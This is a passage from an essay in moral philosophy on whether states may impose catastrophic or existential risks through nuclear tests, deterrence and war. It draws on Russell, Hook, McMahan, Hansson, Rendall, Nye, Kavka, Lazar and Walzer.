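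The figures also need a time period, since Rendall (2022) argues that states cannot keep up nuclear deterrence indefinitely. If the 2 per cent risk is per decade, the cumulative risk passes 11 per cent in sixty years, which makes deterrence more dangerous than a single 10 per cent chance of conquest even by Kavka's standard. The danger of conquest would probably last for decades too, so this doesn't settle which option is more dangerous, but the ranking over the next hundred years may differ from the ranking over the next ten.

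### Red or dead

People argued in the 1950s and 1960s about how bad domination would be, using the slogans "better red than dead" and "better dead than red".

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers took up the question in a 1958 book on the atom bomb and the future of mankind. He believed that the bomb threatened human life and that totalitarian rule threatened everything that made life worth living. If a life without freedom or dignity is not worth having, survival does not automatically come first. Jaspers hoped humanity would avoid both dangers, but he would not rule out risking its existence to prevent totalitarian rule.

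The American philosopher Sidney Hook reached a similar position with less emphasis on what makes life worth living. What is at stake, Hook (1962) writes, is people's freedom to choose their own way of life and to say no to tyranny, as it was in the war against Hitler. He makes several further claims:

- People have often paid a heavy price for freedom, and submission can cost as much. Hook cites the murder of six million Jews.
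- Nobody can be sure that a nuclear war would destroy all life.
- War and surrender are not the only choices. The balance of terror may last until both sides agree to disarm under controls.

The last two claims lower the estimated risk of deterrence, but they don't show that freedom is worth a given chance of extinction. The balance of terror is also the policy whose risk is in dispute.

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, debated this with Hook in the magazine *The New Leader* in 1958. Russell thought that an all-out nuclear war might end the human race. Communist rule over the world would be terrible, he argued, but people would still be alive under it, and tyrannies eventually end. If those were the only two possibilities, he would choose submission. Compton's remark about Nazi slavery expresses the same preference.

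In practice, Russell was proposing measures short of submission. The New Republic's *Bertrand Russell on Negotiations* (1958) records that he wanted talks between the superpowers, a neutral zone in Europe, and an end to the production of nuclear weapons, by Britain alone if necessary. Hook points out that Russell had earlier urged the West to use atomic threats against the Soviet Union. But only the United States had the bomb then, and a war in which one side has a few atomic bombs would not end the human race, so the change fits Russell's reasoning better than Hook suggests.

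One contributor to *The Cold War and the West* (1962), the symposium in which Hook was writing, dismisses both slogans because the choice between Soviet rule and nuclear war may never come, and there is no point in making it in advance. McMahan agrees that no policy offers a straight choice between the two. But a government that decides whether to keep its weapons is already trading a chance of one for a chance of the other, so it needs some view about which is worse.

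McMahan thinks that even people who value freedom above all should regard nuclear destruction as worse than Soviet rule. People who would rather die than live under Soviet rule could still make that choice after a Soviet victory, but a nuclear war would leave no choice to the people it killed. Survivors might not be free either. McMahan cites the historian Michael Howard, who expected any government that emerged from the ruins to be authoritarian.

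This is a good reply to anyone who decides for others based on his own preferences. It is less effective against Jaspers, who was not simply reporting a preference. If total rule would destroy what makes human life valuable, that would be a loss even if most people adapted to it and wanted to go on living. But McMahan could point to the millions already living under Soviet rule, most of whom, he thought, found life worth living.

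Hook's comparison with earlier wars also overlooks the difference between risking some lives and risking everyone's. Many people would risk death to defend their country, but McMahan argues that each may be willing to do so only because others will survive if he dies. Their willingness therefore may not show that a whole people, or all of humanity, could take the same risk together. Lackey describes a dictator who makes a group of a hundred people choose between the certain death of one member, drawn at random, and a 1 per cent chance that all of them die. Each person has a one in a hundred chance of dying either way, but the first option is certain to leave ninety-nine people alive, while the second might leave nobody to carry on anything the group cared about.

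A defender of deterrence might say that future generations have more to fear from conquest than from extinction. If everyone dies, those generations never exist and so lose nothing, whereas conquest would make them live under tyranny. McMahan answers with an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If the Soviets took over the world, different couples would meet, and they would have children at different times. Eventually, no one alive would have existed without the conquest. As long as their lives were worth living, the conquest would not have made them worse off.

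Concern for those people's own interests therefore can't explain why conquest would be bad for the future. The reason has to be impersonal, for example that a world of free people is better than a world of unfree ones. But McMahan argues that, from an impersonal point of view, it surely matters more that future people exist at all than that they live free of Soviet rule. His conclusion holds only if their lives would be worth living and if a world with more such lives is better, which some theories of population ethics deny.

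### Jonas's rule

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. He accepted that people may gamble with their own lives, and that a leader may sometimes gamble with a nation's future to save it from something terrible. But he held that humanity has an unconditional duty to go on existing and no right to end itself, though an individual may perhaps have a right to end his own life. On this view, a government is wrong even to ask how much freedom would justify a one in a million chance of extinction.

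The American diplomat George Kennan held a similar view on religious grounds. *Liberty or Death* describes his belief that conscience must reject the possible destruction of the human race, and objects that he refused to think in such absolute terms about the rest of the Cold War. This is a weak objection, because extinction may deserve an absolute rule even if other Cold War issues, such as foreign aid and colonialism, do not.

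A more serious difficulty is that the rule can be followed only if there is a safe option. If a disarmed country might still be drawn into a nuclear war, then both policies put humanity at some risk and both break the rule. Jonas's followers could say that a government must then make the chance of extinction as small as possible. But this would require it to accept certain conquest to avoid an extra one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction. In *Is Nuclear War Inevitable*, Nye (2022) takes the weaker view that we owe future generations roughly the same chance of survival as we have, but he thinks that life always involves some risk. This view allows a small risk without specifying how small.

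Jonas's rule forbids gambling with humanity's essence as well as its existence. If a world tyranny destroyed people's capacity for freedom and responsibility, a policy that risked such a tyranny would break the rule too. The rule would then give a government no clear guidance on Kavka's choice, because either option might break it.

### Can a tyranny be undone?

Much of the dispute between Russell and Hook depends on how long a world tyranny would last. McMahan writes that Soviet domination "could not be expected to last forever". One contributor to *The Cold War and the West* says that the heritage of the Greeks, the Romans and the West's philosophers, poets and painters would survive a Western defeat, since the Russians valued it too. People who overthrew the regime could draw on that heritage to rebuild.

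Hook doubted that anyone could overthrow a communist world dictatorship. Resistance to Hitler was possible partly because some countries were still free or still fighting him, and no such countries would be left once the whole world had surrendered. The dictatorship, he argued, would set up its own underground to trap real resisters. If it alone had nuclear weapons, it could also threaten to destroy any community that hid resisters. The same fear that had made people surrender would then make them give up the resistance.

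The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991, after about seventy years, is some evidence for Russell, but only weak evidence about how long a regime that ruled the whole world would last. The Soviet Union had richer and freer rivals throughout that time. In 1962 *The Cold War and the West* described a free society beyond the Soviet border as a lasting discomfort to the regime, and a source of "infection" for those of its people who still loved freedom. A world regime would have no such neighbour.

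If a tyranny really were permanent, it might be nearly as bad as extinction, and McMahan's own view of population ethics is consistent with this. He thinks once the quality of life falls below a certain level, no number of extra lives can make up for a further fall. If a permanent tyranny kept everyone below that level, most of the value of humanity's future would be lost, even if each life were still just worth living.

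Suppose that a free future is worth 100 points, a future under permanent tyranny 5, and extinction 0. With the earlier figures, a 2 per cent chance of extinction lowers the expected value by 2 points, and a 10 per cent chance of permanent tyranny lowers it by 9.5. Deterrence is therefore much better if conquest is certain to be permanent. But a temporary tyranny would lower the value of the future by almost nothing on this scale, so disarmament is better if conquest has less than about a one in five chance of being permanent.

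The effects of nuclear war may not be permanent either. McMahan notes that most scientists seemed to think it unlikely to cause extinction. If the 2 per cent is only the chance of war, and one such war in ten would permanently end humanity's future, then deterrence carries a 0.2 per cent risk of that loss. The chance that conquest would be permanent then has to be only about one in fifty for disarmament to be worse. Anyone sure that humanity would recover from a war but not from a conquest would have to call conquest the worse disaster. Kavka's dilemma would then disappear, because deterrence would carry the smaller risk of the lesser disaster.

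Nobody has a good way to estimate the chance that a tyranny would last forever. But people who submitted to a regime believing it would fall could keep trying to bring it down if it lasted longer than they expected, whereas extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake. This is a reason to lean towards Russell when the probabilities are unclear, though a weaker one if Hook was right that nobody could resist a regime with a monopoly of nuclear weapons.

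## May people be exposed to the risk without their consent?

A Swedish farmer in July 1945 belonged to neither side in the war and had never heard of the atomic bomb. If the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere, he would have died with everyone else. The Americans might have had excellent reasons to fear defeat or tyranny more than their own weapon, but he could still have asked what gave them the right to risk his life.

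### Thresholds and vetoes

If the farmer has a right not to be killed, he presumably also has some right not to be endangered. That right can't cover every danger, or nobody would be allowed to drive. But if people had no such right, a man who pointed a half-loaded revolver at a sleeping stranger and pulled the trigger would wrong nobody if the chamber happened to be empty.

The philosopher Robert Nozick saw a problem with the idea that the right lapses when the probability is small enough. People who believe in rights usually think that stealing even a penny violates them. Since they set no minimum on the harm, it is hard to see why they may set one on the probability. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, agrees that the threshold can't be derived from a theory of rights and would have to come from somewhere else. He reports that the most common proposals for a risk of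 death too small to worry about are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Compton's three in a million falls between them, so the farmer would have a complaint only under the second.

Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable even for a project that isn't a wartime secret, because any one person could then block everyday activities that put others at risk, such as driving or lighting a coal fire. Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. But cautious people and bold people follow different rules about risk, and Hansson thinks nobody has shown that they would settle on a common one.

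### Compensation, exchange and reasonable rejection

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick considers letting people impose risks on others as long as they compensate anyone they harm. This works for broken windows but not for igniting the atmosphere, which would kill everyone who could pay or receive compensation.

A state could instead compensate people for the risk in advance. American regulators today value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, and at that rate compensation for a three-in-a-million chance of death would be $30. Paying that to everyone alive in 1945 would have cost about $70 billion in today's money, around twice the cost of the whole Manhattan Project. No government has offered such compensation, and people who would refuse the $30 would still have a complaint.

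Nozick also thinks that we can owe compensation to people when we forbid them to do something risky. If we forbid an epileptic to drive because he might have a seizure, we should make up for what he loses, since driving is an ordinary and important part of life. Similarly, neutral countries that demand that a threatened state give up a weapon might owe it some other protection. However, Nozick would not compensate someone for a ban on playing Russian roulette on other people. A weapon that might kill everyone has something in common with both cases.

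Hansson argues in *The Ethics of Risk* that everyone has a right against exposure to risk, but that a fair exchange of risks can override it. The exposure has to be part of an equitable system that benefits each person it endangers. Driving roughly meets this condition, because most people endangered by other people's cars also benefit from cars. A factory that enriches a country while people living near the factory breathe its fumes does not meet it, even if the total benefit exceeds the total harm.

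Military projects are hard to justify as a fair exchange of risks because military advantage is relative. Two drivers who endanger each other both get where they are going, but if two rivals both build the same dangerous weapon, they double the danger and neither gains on the other. Neutral countries are exposed to the danger without getting the weapon. A defender of the project who calls the exchange fair has to show that the project benefits outsiders too, for example by keeping the peace.

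Contractualists, such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. They compare one person's complaint with another's and do not add up many small complaints to outweigh a large one. But they disagree about whether to judge a complaint by the person's prospects before the act or by what actually happens to that person.

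Hansson gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Expected deaths are 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if he doesn't. Hansson thinks a rational manager may still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to expose one person to so much danger. Contractualists who judge by prospects would agree, since his risk is 900 times larger than any neighbour's. But if the neighbours' risks are independent, the chance that they all survive is only about 1 in 22,000. Contractualists who judge by outcomes will therefore expect some neighbours to die, and each of them would lose as much as the repairman would have.

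### The toll and the gamble

A harder case uses Compton's limit to compare two projects in a world of 2.3 billion people. The first is certain to kill 6,900 people, picked at random. The second has a three in a million chance of killing everybody, and otherwise kills nobody.

| | The toll | The gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 6,900 | 6,900 |
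| Chance that nobody dies | None | 999,997 in a million |
| Largest possible number of deaths | 6,900 | 2.3 billion |

Anyone who considers only each person's chance of death beforehand has to treat the two projects alike, and will probably find both easy to accept. The average person in Britain has a three-in-a-million chance of dying on the roads every six or seven weeks.

People who judge by outcomes can distinguish between the projects, but they disagree about which is worse. A contractualist of this kind will find the toll much harder to justify, because it is certain to kill 6,900 people for the benefit of everyone else. The gamble will almost certainly leave nobody with a complaint, and if it goes wrong, there will be no survivors who benefited from the deaths. But someone who cares about the total loss may find the gamble far worse, because it could kill 2.3 billion people, 333,333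 times as many, and end humanity's future.

People may recoil from 120 certain deaths because somebody is sure to be sacrificed, which isn't true of the collider gamble. That difference weakens Kent's comparison between the two.

One objection applies specifically to the gamble, and even people who judge a risk by each person's prospects can accept it. A mother who dies in the toll leaves her children alive, but if the gamble kills her, it kills them too. Her own chance of death is the same, yet the gamble gives her worse prospects if she cares about anyone or anything that would outlast her. Lackey's dictator offers a hundred people a choice between the certain death of one of them and a 1 per cent chance that all of them die, and they have the same reason to prefer the certain death.

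### Who shares the benefit?

Americans at home had the most to gain from the bomb. The war killed about 400,000 of their servicemen in under four years, out of a population of about 140 million. That is roughly two in a million a day, so Compton's three in a million equaled the average American's risk from about a day and a half of war. A bomb that shortened the war by two days would have left that person safer. The benefit was uneven, since a soldier waiting to invade Japan stood to gain far more than an elderly civilian. Still, it's plausible that most Americans would have accepted the exchange.

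How much the Swedish farmer stood to gain from an Allied bomb depended on the date. He arguably had a large stake in it when Germany might still have won and ruled Europe. But Germany had surrendered by the day of the test, and a quicker victory over Japan did little for his safety, so he bore the same risk as an American for much less benefit.

A child in Hiroshima faced the same chance that the atmosphere would ignite, and she also lived in a city where the Americans might use the bomb. She might have gained from an early end to the war, which would also have ended the air raids and the hunger. But a state that is bombing her can't fairly count this as compensation for the risk, because it would be ending harm that it was itself inflicting.

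Judging a risk by each individual's prospects gives an odd result when the danger falls mainly on people nearby. The islanders downwind of Castle Bravo had a much larger chance of harm than the Swedish farmer ever had, and got almost nothing in return. Each islander's complaint is therefore much stronger than his, even though there were only a few hundred of them and the worst outcome he faced was everyone's death. That seems right as a matter of fairness to individuals, but it means such fairness can't be the whole objection to risking catastrophe.

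The imbalance between danger and benefit is worse in a nuclear war than it was in 1945. Rendall (2021), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that most of the damage from a major nuclear war would fall on third parties. These would include people in neutral countries and animals, but the largest group would be future generations.

### The bill for later generations

Rendall (2007) argues in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation* that nuclear weapons make us safer at the expense of people a few centuries from now. He assumes for the sake of argument that enemy civilians are legitimate targets and that nuclear weapons make war between great powers less likely. Even so, a catastrophic war will eventually happen unless the yearly chance of nuclear war keeps falling, and it probably won't happen in our lifetimes.

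Rendall tests this arrangement with an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules selfish people would choose if they did not know their place in society. In Rendall's version, they also do not know whether they will be born in 1960, 2400 or 3700. The benefits of deterrence might last a century or two, but people might live with the war's damage for thousands of years, so they would be likely to be born after it. Rendall thinks nobody would agree to rely on thousands of warheads under those conditions. He reaches the same conclusion by treating the planet as an inheritance held in trust, and by adding up benefits and suffering over time.

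Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, rejects the claim that nuclear war is inevitable. He argues that the risk, unlike the odds of a coin toss, can change because people learn from experience, and that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made war less likely in 1963. He cites a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin: if the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent this year and falls by a fifth every year, the total chance over all time is only about 5 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but Rendall thinks a steady fall is optimistic, and that people who expect rivalry between states to last forever have no reason to predict such a fall.

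Nye has also argued that future generations would want liberty as well as life, and that we take risks for other goods whenever we get into a car. Rendall answers that driving puts a few people at risk for a few decades, while nuclear war threatens conditions that life may need for millions of years. He asks whether the Crusaders, had they possessed nuclear weapons, would have been entitled to risk a holocaust to keep Jerusalem Christian. It's a good question, because the Crusaders were at least as sure of their cause as anyone in the Cold War. But liberty may be a more lasting value than the cause of a twelfth-century religious war, so the comparison assumes a likeness that a defender of deterrence would dispute.

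"Exploitation" may also be too strong a word. Every generation before the war would benefit from deterrence, and each could try to end the arrangement. Rendall concedes that if only one generation stood to suffer, we might defend deterrence as a gamble that every generation takes on the same terms. His charge therefore depends largely on the damage lasting long after the people who took the gamble have died.

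His practical advice is more cautious than the charge suggests. States that had disarmed might rush to rearm during a conflict, which could make a catastrophic war more likely. He recommends that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals to around 200 warheads each. Even if these cuts brought a smaller war sooner, he thinks that war would be fairer than an unlimited war later, because the people who enjoyed the protection would suffer more of the harm.

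Future people can't press for any of this themselves. In *False Twins*, Stärk (2025) compares nuclear deterrence with climate change, which also lets the living benefit while passing on the danger. She argues that the nuclear injustice is harder to recognise, partly because nobody can predict when the harm will come and the public gives it little attention.

### Danger as a tool

Nuclear deterrence faces a problem that Nye calls the usability paradox. Nuclear weapons deter only if there is some prospect that they will be used, but the easier they are to use, the more likely a disaster becomes.

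Schelling explained how a war that nobody wants can still serve as a threat. A government that threatens to start a nuclear war over a small territory is threatening suicide, so its opponent may not believe it. A threat to take a step that might escalate out of control is more believable. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance" and compared it to rocking a boat. In a nuclear crisis, such a threat also endangers a few billion people who have no part in the quarrel.

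The longer a conventional war lasts, the more nuclear risk it can create. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) models a conventional war that might turn nuclear by accident at any moment. Evenly matched armies take longer to reach a result, which leaves more time for a false alarm or a misread map. In the model, if an evenly matched war has a 1 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear exchange, a war that one side is 90 per cent likely to win has about a 0.4 per cent chance. Governments therefore have a reason to finish quickly, sometimes by using more force. Schram thinks this may help to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so decisively. Doing so may have made the rest of the world safer, but it harmed the Hungarians.

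In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both superpowers acted in ways that raised the risk of nuclear war. The Soviet Union had secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, and on 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" to stop more from arriving. Over the next few days, the Soviets hurried to finish the missile bases, an American reconnaissance plane was shot down, and more than 100,000 American troops gathered in Florida for a possible invasion. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

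*The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) reports that Schelling expected a humiliating Soviet defeat and could not understand why the president's circle was so anxious. Schelling thought that leaders would grow more careful as they neared the brink, and that wars came from decisions, not accidents. But Katzenstein describes a danger spread across base commanders and submarine captains whom neither leader fully controlled. By the end, he argues, Kennedy and Khrushchev had stopped fighting each other and were both trying to avoid a war that might start without either of them choosing it.

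The Cuban missile crisis shows how hard it is to justify such a risk to the people who bear it. Nobody asked the Swedes, or even the Americans, whether removing the missiles was worth a one in three chance of war, which was reportedly Kennedy's estimate. The crisis ended in a trade that the two sides could possibly have reached with less danger. Nye notes that even a slight prospect of nuclear war deterred Kennedy, although the United States had an overwhelming nuclear advantage. If a slight prospect is enough to deter, a government that creates a large one exposes bystanders to more danger than deterrence requires.

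### Are civilians hostages?

Many critics of deterrence say it holds civilians hostage. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared it to tying babies to the bumpers of cars. People might drive more carefully and fewer might die, but it would still be a terrible way to treat the babies.

Nye replies that citizens under deterrence do not suffer the anxiety that Ramsey's example suggests. This misses the point, because sedating the babies would not make it acceptable to tie them to car bumpers. Ramsey objects to using people as tools, whether or not they notice.

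The philosopher Gerald Dworkin tried to isolate that complaint with two imaginary machines, which Kavka discusses. Both can deflect half of all incoming missiles. The "autoretaliator" sends them to targets its owner chooses, in this case enemy cities. The "bounce-back" device can only return them to their launch sites, which may be near cities. The two machines might kill the same number of civilians, but Dworkin thinks only the bounce-back device is permissible. Its owner would be just as happy if the enemy moved its launch sites into the desert, while the autoretaliator's owner wants civilians in danger.

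Kavka accepts that the two owners have different values, but doubts that this difference means only one of them acts wrongly. He says that someone trapped in a room with dynamite about to explode may throw it out of the window, even though it might injure passers-by. But the person who throws the dynamite gains nothing from the passers-by being there, so the example doesn't show that we may endanger people because their danger is useful. At most it shows that we may sometimes shift a danger onto others, which Dworkin could accept.

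Dworkin also argues that a state must be able to show the people it threatens that the policy benefits them overall. Kavka finds this too strict, since we quarantine people with infectious diseases without showing that every patient benefits, and allow driving without showing that every non-driver does. He thinks a practice can be justified if its benefits to some people sufficiently outweigh the burdens it places on others. Hansson's factory is a problem for this view, because its neighbours might still have a fair complaint even if its benefits greatly outweighed its burdens.

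Using a danger as a threat also raises a more practical worry. A government that relies on fear will not want to reduce the danger below the level that keeps its opponent afraid. Bystanders therefore have less reason to trust it to keep the risk as low as possible than they would if the danger were only a side effect.

### Intending what would be wrong

Carrying out a threat against cities may be worse than making it. Suppose that a surprise attack has already destroyed a country. If its surviving submarines retaliate, they will kill millions of innocent people and save nobody. Kavka finds three statements about such cases that are hard to deny but can't all be true:

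- It would be wrong to retaliate after an attack.
- It is permissible to form the intention to retaliate, because nothing else will reliably prevent the attack.
- It is wrong to intend to do something that it would be wrong to do.

Kavka rejects the principle that it is always wrong to intend a wrongful act. We normally condemn an intention because it leads to the act, but a deterrent intention, if it works, also prevents the situation in which anyone would carry it out. He compares this to a billionaire who will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a mildly poisonous liquid tomorrow afternoon. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but no reason to drink once you have been paid.

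The comparison also shows why the solution is uncomfortable. If you know that you will have no reason to drink the toxin, it is hard to see how you can sincerely intend to. Kavka argues that a rational and morally good leader can't sincerely intend to retaliate either. To protect her people, she may have to become a worse person, or hand the decision to a machine or a more vengeful officer. The safety of the enemy's civilians then depends on someone or something that will kill them if deterrence fails.

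A state could keep its weapons without deciding in advance whether to use them, or plan to strike only military targets far from cities. Kavka doubts that either policy would necessarily protect civilians, because a weaker threat might deter less reliably and more of them might die. He may be right, but nobody has good evidence about how much weaker the deterrent would be. His argument also depends on the threat being very likely to work, which is a hard condition to meet at Kennedy's odds.

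### When the risk is high

Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, argues that killing an innocent person is a more serious wrong the more likely the killer thought it was. In his example, Allie demolishes a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, she has checked the building and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that someone is there. In another, she has heard a voice and thinks the chance is 80 per cent. Most people would blame her more in the second version, and Lazar thinks that what she did to Bruce was also worse.

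Part of his reason is that her choice shows how little she respects Bruce. If Allie goes ahead at 80 per cent, she treats an innocent life as worth no more than 1.25 times the profit from the demolition. At 1 per cent, she could value it at up to 100 times the profit. The same calculation is fairly favourable to Compton. Someone who runs a three-in-a-million risk of killing everybody treats their lives as worth no more than about 330,000 times the gain. If the gain is 30,000 lives, roughly the number lost in a day of the war, the limit is 10 billion lives, several times the number of people then alive.

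If the chance of disaster is one in three, the possible loss can be at most three times the gain, and removing the missiles from Cuba was not worth a third of the lives that an all-out nuclear war would have taken. We should be careful with this figure because, as Nye points out, Kennedy was estimating the chance of war, not necessarily of unlimited nuclear war. Allie could also have left the building standing, while Kennedy may have thought that accepting the missiles would bring a worse crisis later. We can't infer how much a leader values lives from the risk he takes unless we know how dangerous he thought the alternative was.

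Lazar's other reason is that people have an interest in being secure, which means more than escaping harm. Someone who leaves my life to luck sets back my interests even if I escape unharmed. By this standard, the people who lived through the missile crisis still have a complaint, even though it ended peacefully.

### Nye's conditions and Rohlfing's reply

Nye, who once ran American policy on the spread of nuclear weapons, thinks deterrence can be acceptable if states meet conditions taken from just war theory: a just and proportionate cause, limits on means, and prudence about consequences. From these he derives five rules. States should treat self-defence as a just but limited cause, never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons, minimise harm to innocent people, reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term, and try to rely less on nuclear weapons over time.

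He argues that every available policy, including deterrence, carries some risk, and that one state disarming alone might encourage aggressors.

In *The Myth of “Just” Nuclear Deterrence*, Rohlfing accepts the five rules as an excellent framework but argues that deterrence can't satisfy them. To make a threat credible, a state has to plan attacks, train crews and rehearse launches, as it does with normal weapons. She doubts that a large nuclear exchange could count as self-defence, because it could starve billions of people in countries that had no part in the war. Governments have also rejected steps that would reduce the danger, such as deep cuts or taking missiles off high alert, arguing that these would weaken the threat.

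Her last point is the strongest, because it shows that the conflict of interest between a deterring state and its bystanders affects actual policy. But it counts most against large arsenals on high alert. Nye could reply that a small submarine force with no plans for a first strike would come much closer to following his rules, and Rohlfing says little about whether such a deterrent would still be unjust in practice.

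She would probably object to it anyway, because she asks whether any level of man-made existential risk is acceptable. She wants a security system whose failure could not bring down civilisation, built on a legal ban and strict monitoring of nuclear technology. That is a reasonable goal, but people would still know how to build the weapons, and Rendall's worry about states rearming during a war applies to her system too. Her system might greatly reduce the risk without removing it, and then she would also need to say how small a risk is acceptable.

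Rohlfing can at least claim that many bystanders agree with her. Nye records that 91 states, none of which had nuclear weapons, had signed a treaty to ban them by 2022. Governments signed the treaty, and many of their citizens may never have heard of it, but it is the closest we have to evidence of whether people who were never consulted accept the risk.

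## What does the ethics of war permit?

Nye and Rohlfing disagree about nuclear deterrence, but both judge it by just war theory, the tradition of thought about when a state may go to war and how it may fight. Just war theory permits acts that would be crimes in peacetime, including some certain to kill civilians. It might therefore permit a government at war to run a risk that nobody could defend in peacetime.

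### Four tests

A dangerous military project has to pass at least four of the theory's tests:

- Just cause: the project must serve an aim worth fighting for, such as resisting an invasion.
- Reasonable chance of success: it must be likely enough to advance that aim.
- Necessity: no less harmful option would achieve the aim.
- Proportionality: the harm must not be excessive compared with the good.

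Necessity and proportionality are different requirements, though people often confuse them. Suppose an army can stop an invasion by blowing up either a dam, which will drown ten villagers, or a bridge, which will hurt nobody. Blowing up the dam may be proportionate if the invaders would kill thousands, but it is unnecessary because the army could blow up the bridge instead. If there were no bridge, blowing up the dam would be necessary, but it would still be disproportionate if the invaders had only come to steal sheep.

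The Philosophers' Magazine's *Should You Stand Your Ground* defines necessity as a requirement to use the least harmful means of averting a threat. This is hard to apply when the options differ in their chance of working. McMahan's *The Limits of Self-Defense* describes two ways to save 100 innocent people. The first kills ten people. The second is more likely to work and kills three, but two are innocent bystanders. The traditional test rules out the first. McMahan thinks this is perverse, presumably because the ten would all be attackers. If he is right, a government can't dismiss a blockade or an offer of peace terms just because a weapon that endangers the whole world is more likely to work.

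Attackers and bystanders also matter differently for proportionality. According to *Proportionality in War*, we may kill a culpable attacker to save his victim even if his death is not the lesser evil. Killing a bystander must be the lesser evil, which means that the alternative must be substantially worse. Nearly everyone on Earth is a bystander to any given war, so the expected benefits of a risk to everyone should far exceed its expected harms. If "substantially" means ten times, a risk at Compton's limit of 6,900 expected deaths would have to save 69,000 lives. At 30,000 deaths a day, the Second World War still killed that many people in little more than two days.

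The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* describes a broader view, on which a person is liable to a harm if he has a duty to bear it, much as people are liable to pay taxes. A defender of the bomb could argue that everybody had a duty to bear a very small risk to help defeat Hitler. This argument is plausible for 1942, but Hitler was dead by the time of the Trinity test.

### Harm that is only probable

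An ambulance taking a man with a broken leg to hospital might hit and kill a child. The child's death would be out of proportion to the benefit of treating the leg, but the journey is permissible because the accident is so unlikely. Proportionality therefore has to take account of probability, and the obvious way to do that is to compare expected harm with expected good.

This comparison can go wrong, however. Suppose a stadium guard sees a man running towards the crowd, and there is a 1 in 500 chance that he is carrying a bomb that will kill 1,000 people. Shooting him would save two lives on average and kill one person. But he is almost certainly innocent, and many people would think it wrong to shoot. The same comparison would support attacks on dangerous projects. A neutral country that accepted Compton's limit, and saw no benefit in the bomb, could have claimed that killing a few thousand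 people at Los Alamos was a proportionate way to stop the test.

One explanation of the stadium case is that a tiny chance of many deaths should count for less than its expected value when the other option is almost certain to kill. If so, this discount helps the bomb's defenders, because the war was certain to kill people every day and the test was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Another explanation is that the guard would be killing someone himself, whereas a government that cancels a test only lets a war continue. This explanation doesn't help the bomb's defenders, because running the test is the act that might kill innocent people.

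People also disagree about whether to judge an act by the facts, by the evidence available or by what the person believed. Lazar sets out all three standards, and the verdict on the Trinity test differs depending on which is used. If the facts are the standard, the test put nobody in danger of a burning atmosphere. If the evidence is the standard, the verdict depends on how good the calculations were in July 1945. If belief is the standard, Bethe took no risk, while Compton may have taken a three-in-a-million risk.

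Nobody can follow the factual standard in advance. The belief standard is too lenient, because a leader who never asked about the danger would pass it. The evidence standard is better for guiding decisions, as long as it includes a duty to look for evidence when the possible harm is vast. Under that standard, the secrecy that kept outsiders from checking the calculations would count against the Manhattan Project.

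People who judge an act by the evidence can still treat small probabilities differently. Lazar mentions judging the act by whether it was sufficiently likely to be wrongful, or by the expected value of the choices. The first approach has the same weakness as ignoring small probabilities, since it would permit the Trinity test whatever the test's purpose. Using expected value, with a margin to protect bystanders, at least requires the government to show that the project is worth something.

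### Supreme emergency

In 1939 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, wanted to lay mines in the waters of neutral Norway to cut off Germany's supply of iron ore. He called Britain's situation a "supreme emergency". The philosopher Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, thinks Churchill was exaggerating, since there had been little fighting in western Europe by then. The British laid the mines on 8 April 1940, and Germany invaded Norway the next day, mainly in response to months of British planning that its agents had discovered. The British plan failed to stop the ore, and Norwegians suffered the consequences of the risk Britain had taken.

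Walzer thinks that supreme emergencies exist, and that a state in one may deliberately kill innocent people. The danger must be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. Ordinary defeat is not enough, even when it is imminent, because it may mean only lost territory or a heavy fine. His example of a sufficiently horrifying danger is Nazi rule, which he calls "evil objectified in the world".

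Walzer's main case is the British bombing of German cities. In June 1940 British bomber crews had orders to identify and aim at particular targets, but by November they were aiming at city centres, and by early 1942 at residential districts. The change was partly due to poor accuracy. A 1941 study found that only about two in nine of the bombers sent out dropped their bombs within five miles of their target. Walzer estimates that the campaign killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians.

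Walzer describes Britain's decision to bomb German cities as a wager of a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil". Britain had no other way to attack Germany in 1940, and he argues that the bombing was justifiable if a German victory would otherwise have been much more likely. He declines to put numbers on this, but his argument depends on how much the bombing reduced the chance of defeat. Bombers that usually missed by more than five miles may not have reduced it by much, and Walzer admits that Churchill had no right to be certain that bombing would work.

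In Walzer's view, the emergency lasted only from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. In July 1942 Churchill noted that Russian victories and American help had opened other ways to win, but the raids continued and grew heavier. The great majority of the civilians killed died after that point. Arthur Harris, who ran the bombing campaign, argued that it would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer rejects this defence even if Harris was right. He thinks that avoiding a disaster can justify breaking the rule against killing civilians, but that winning sooner or with fewer deaths cannot.

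### Why should a state's survival count for so much?

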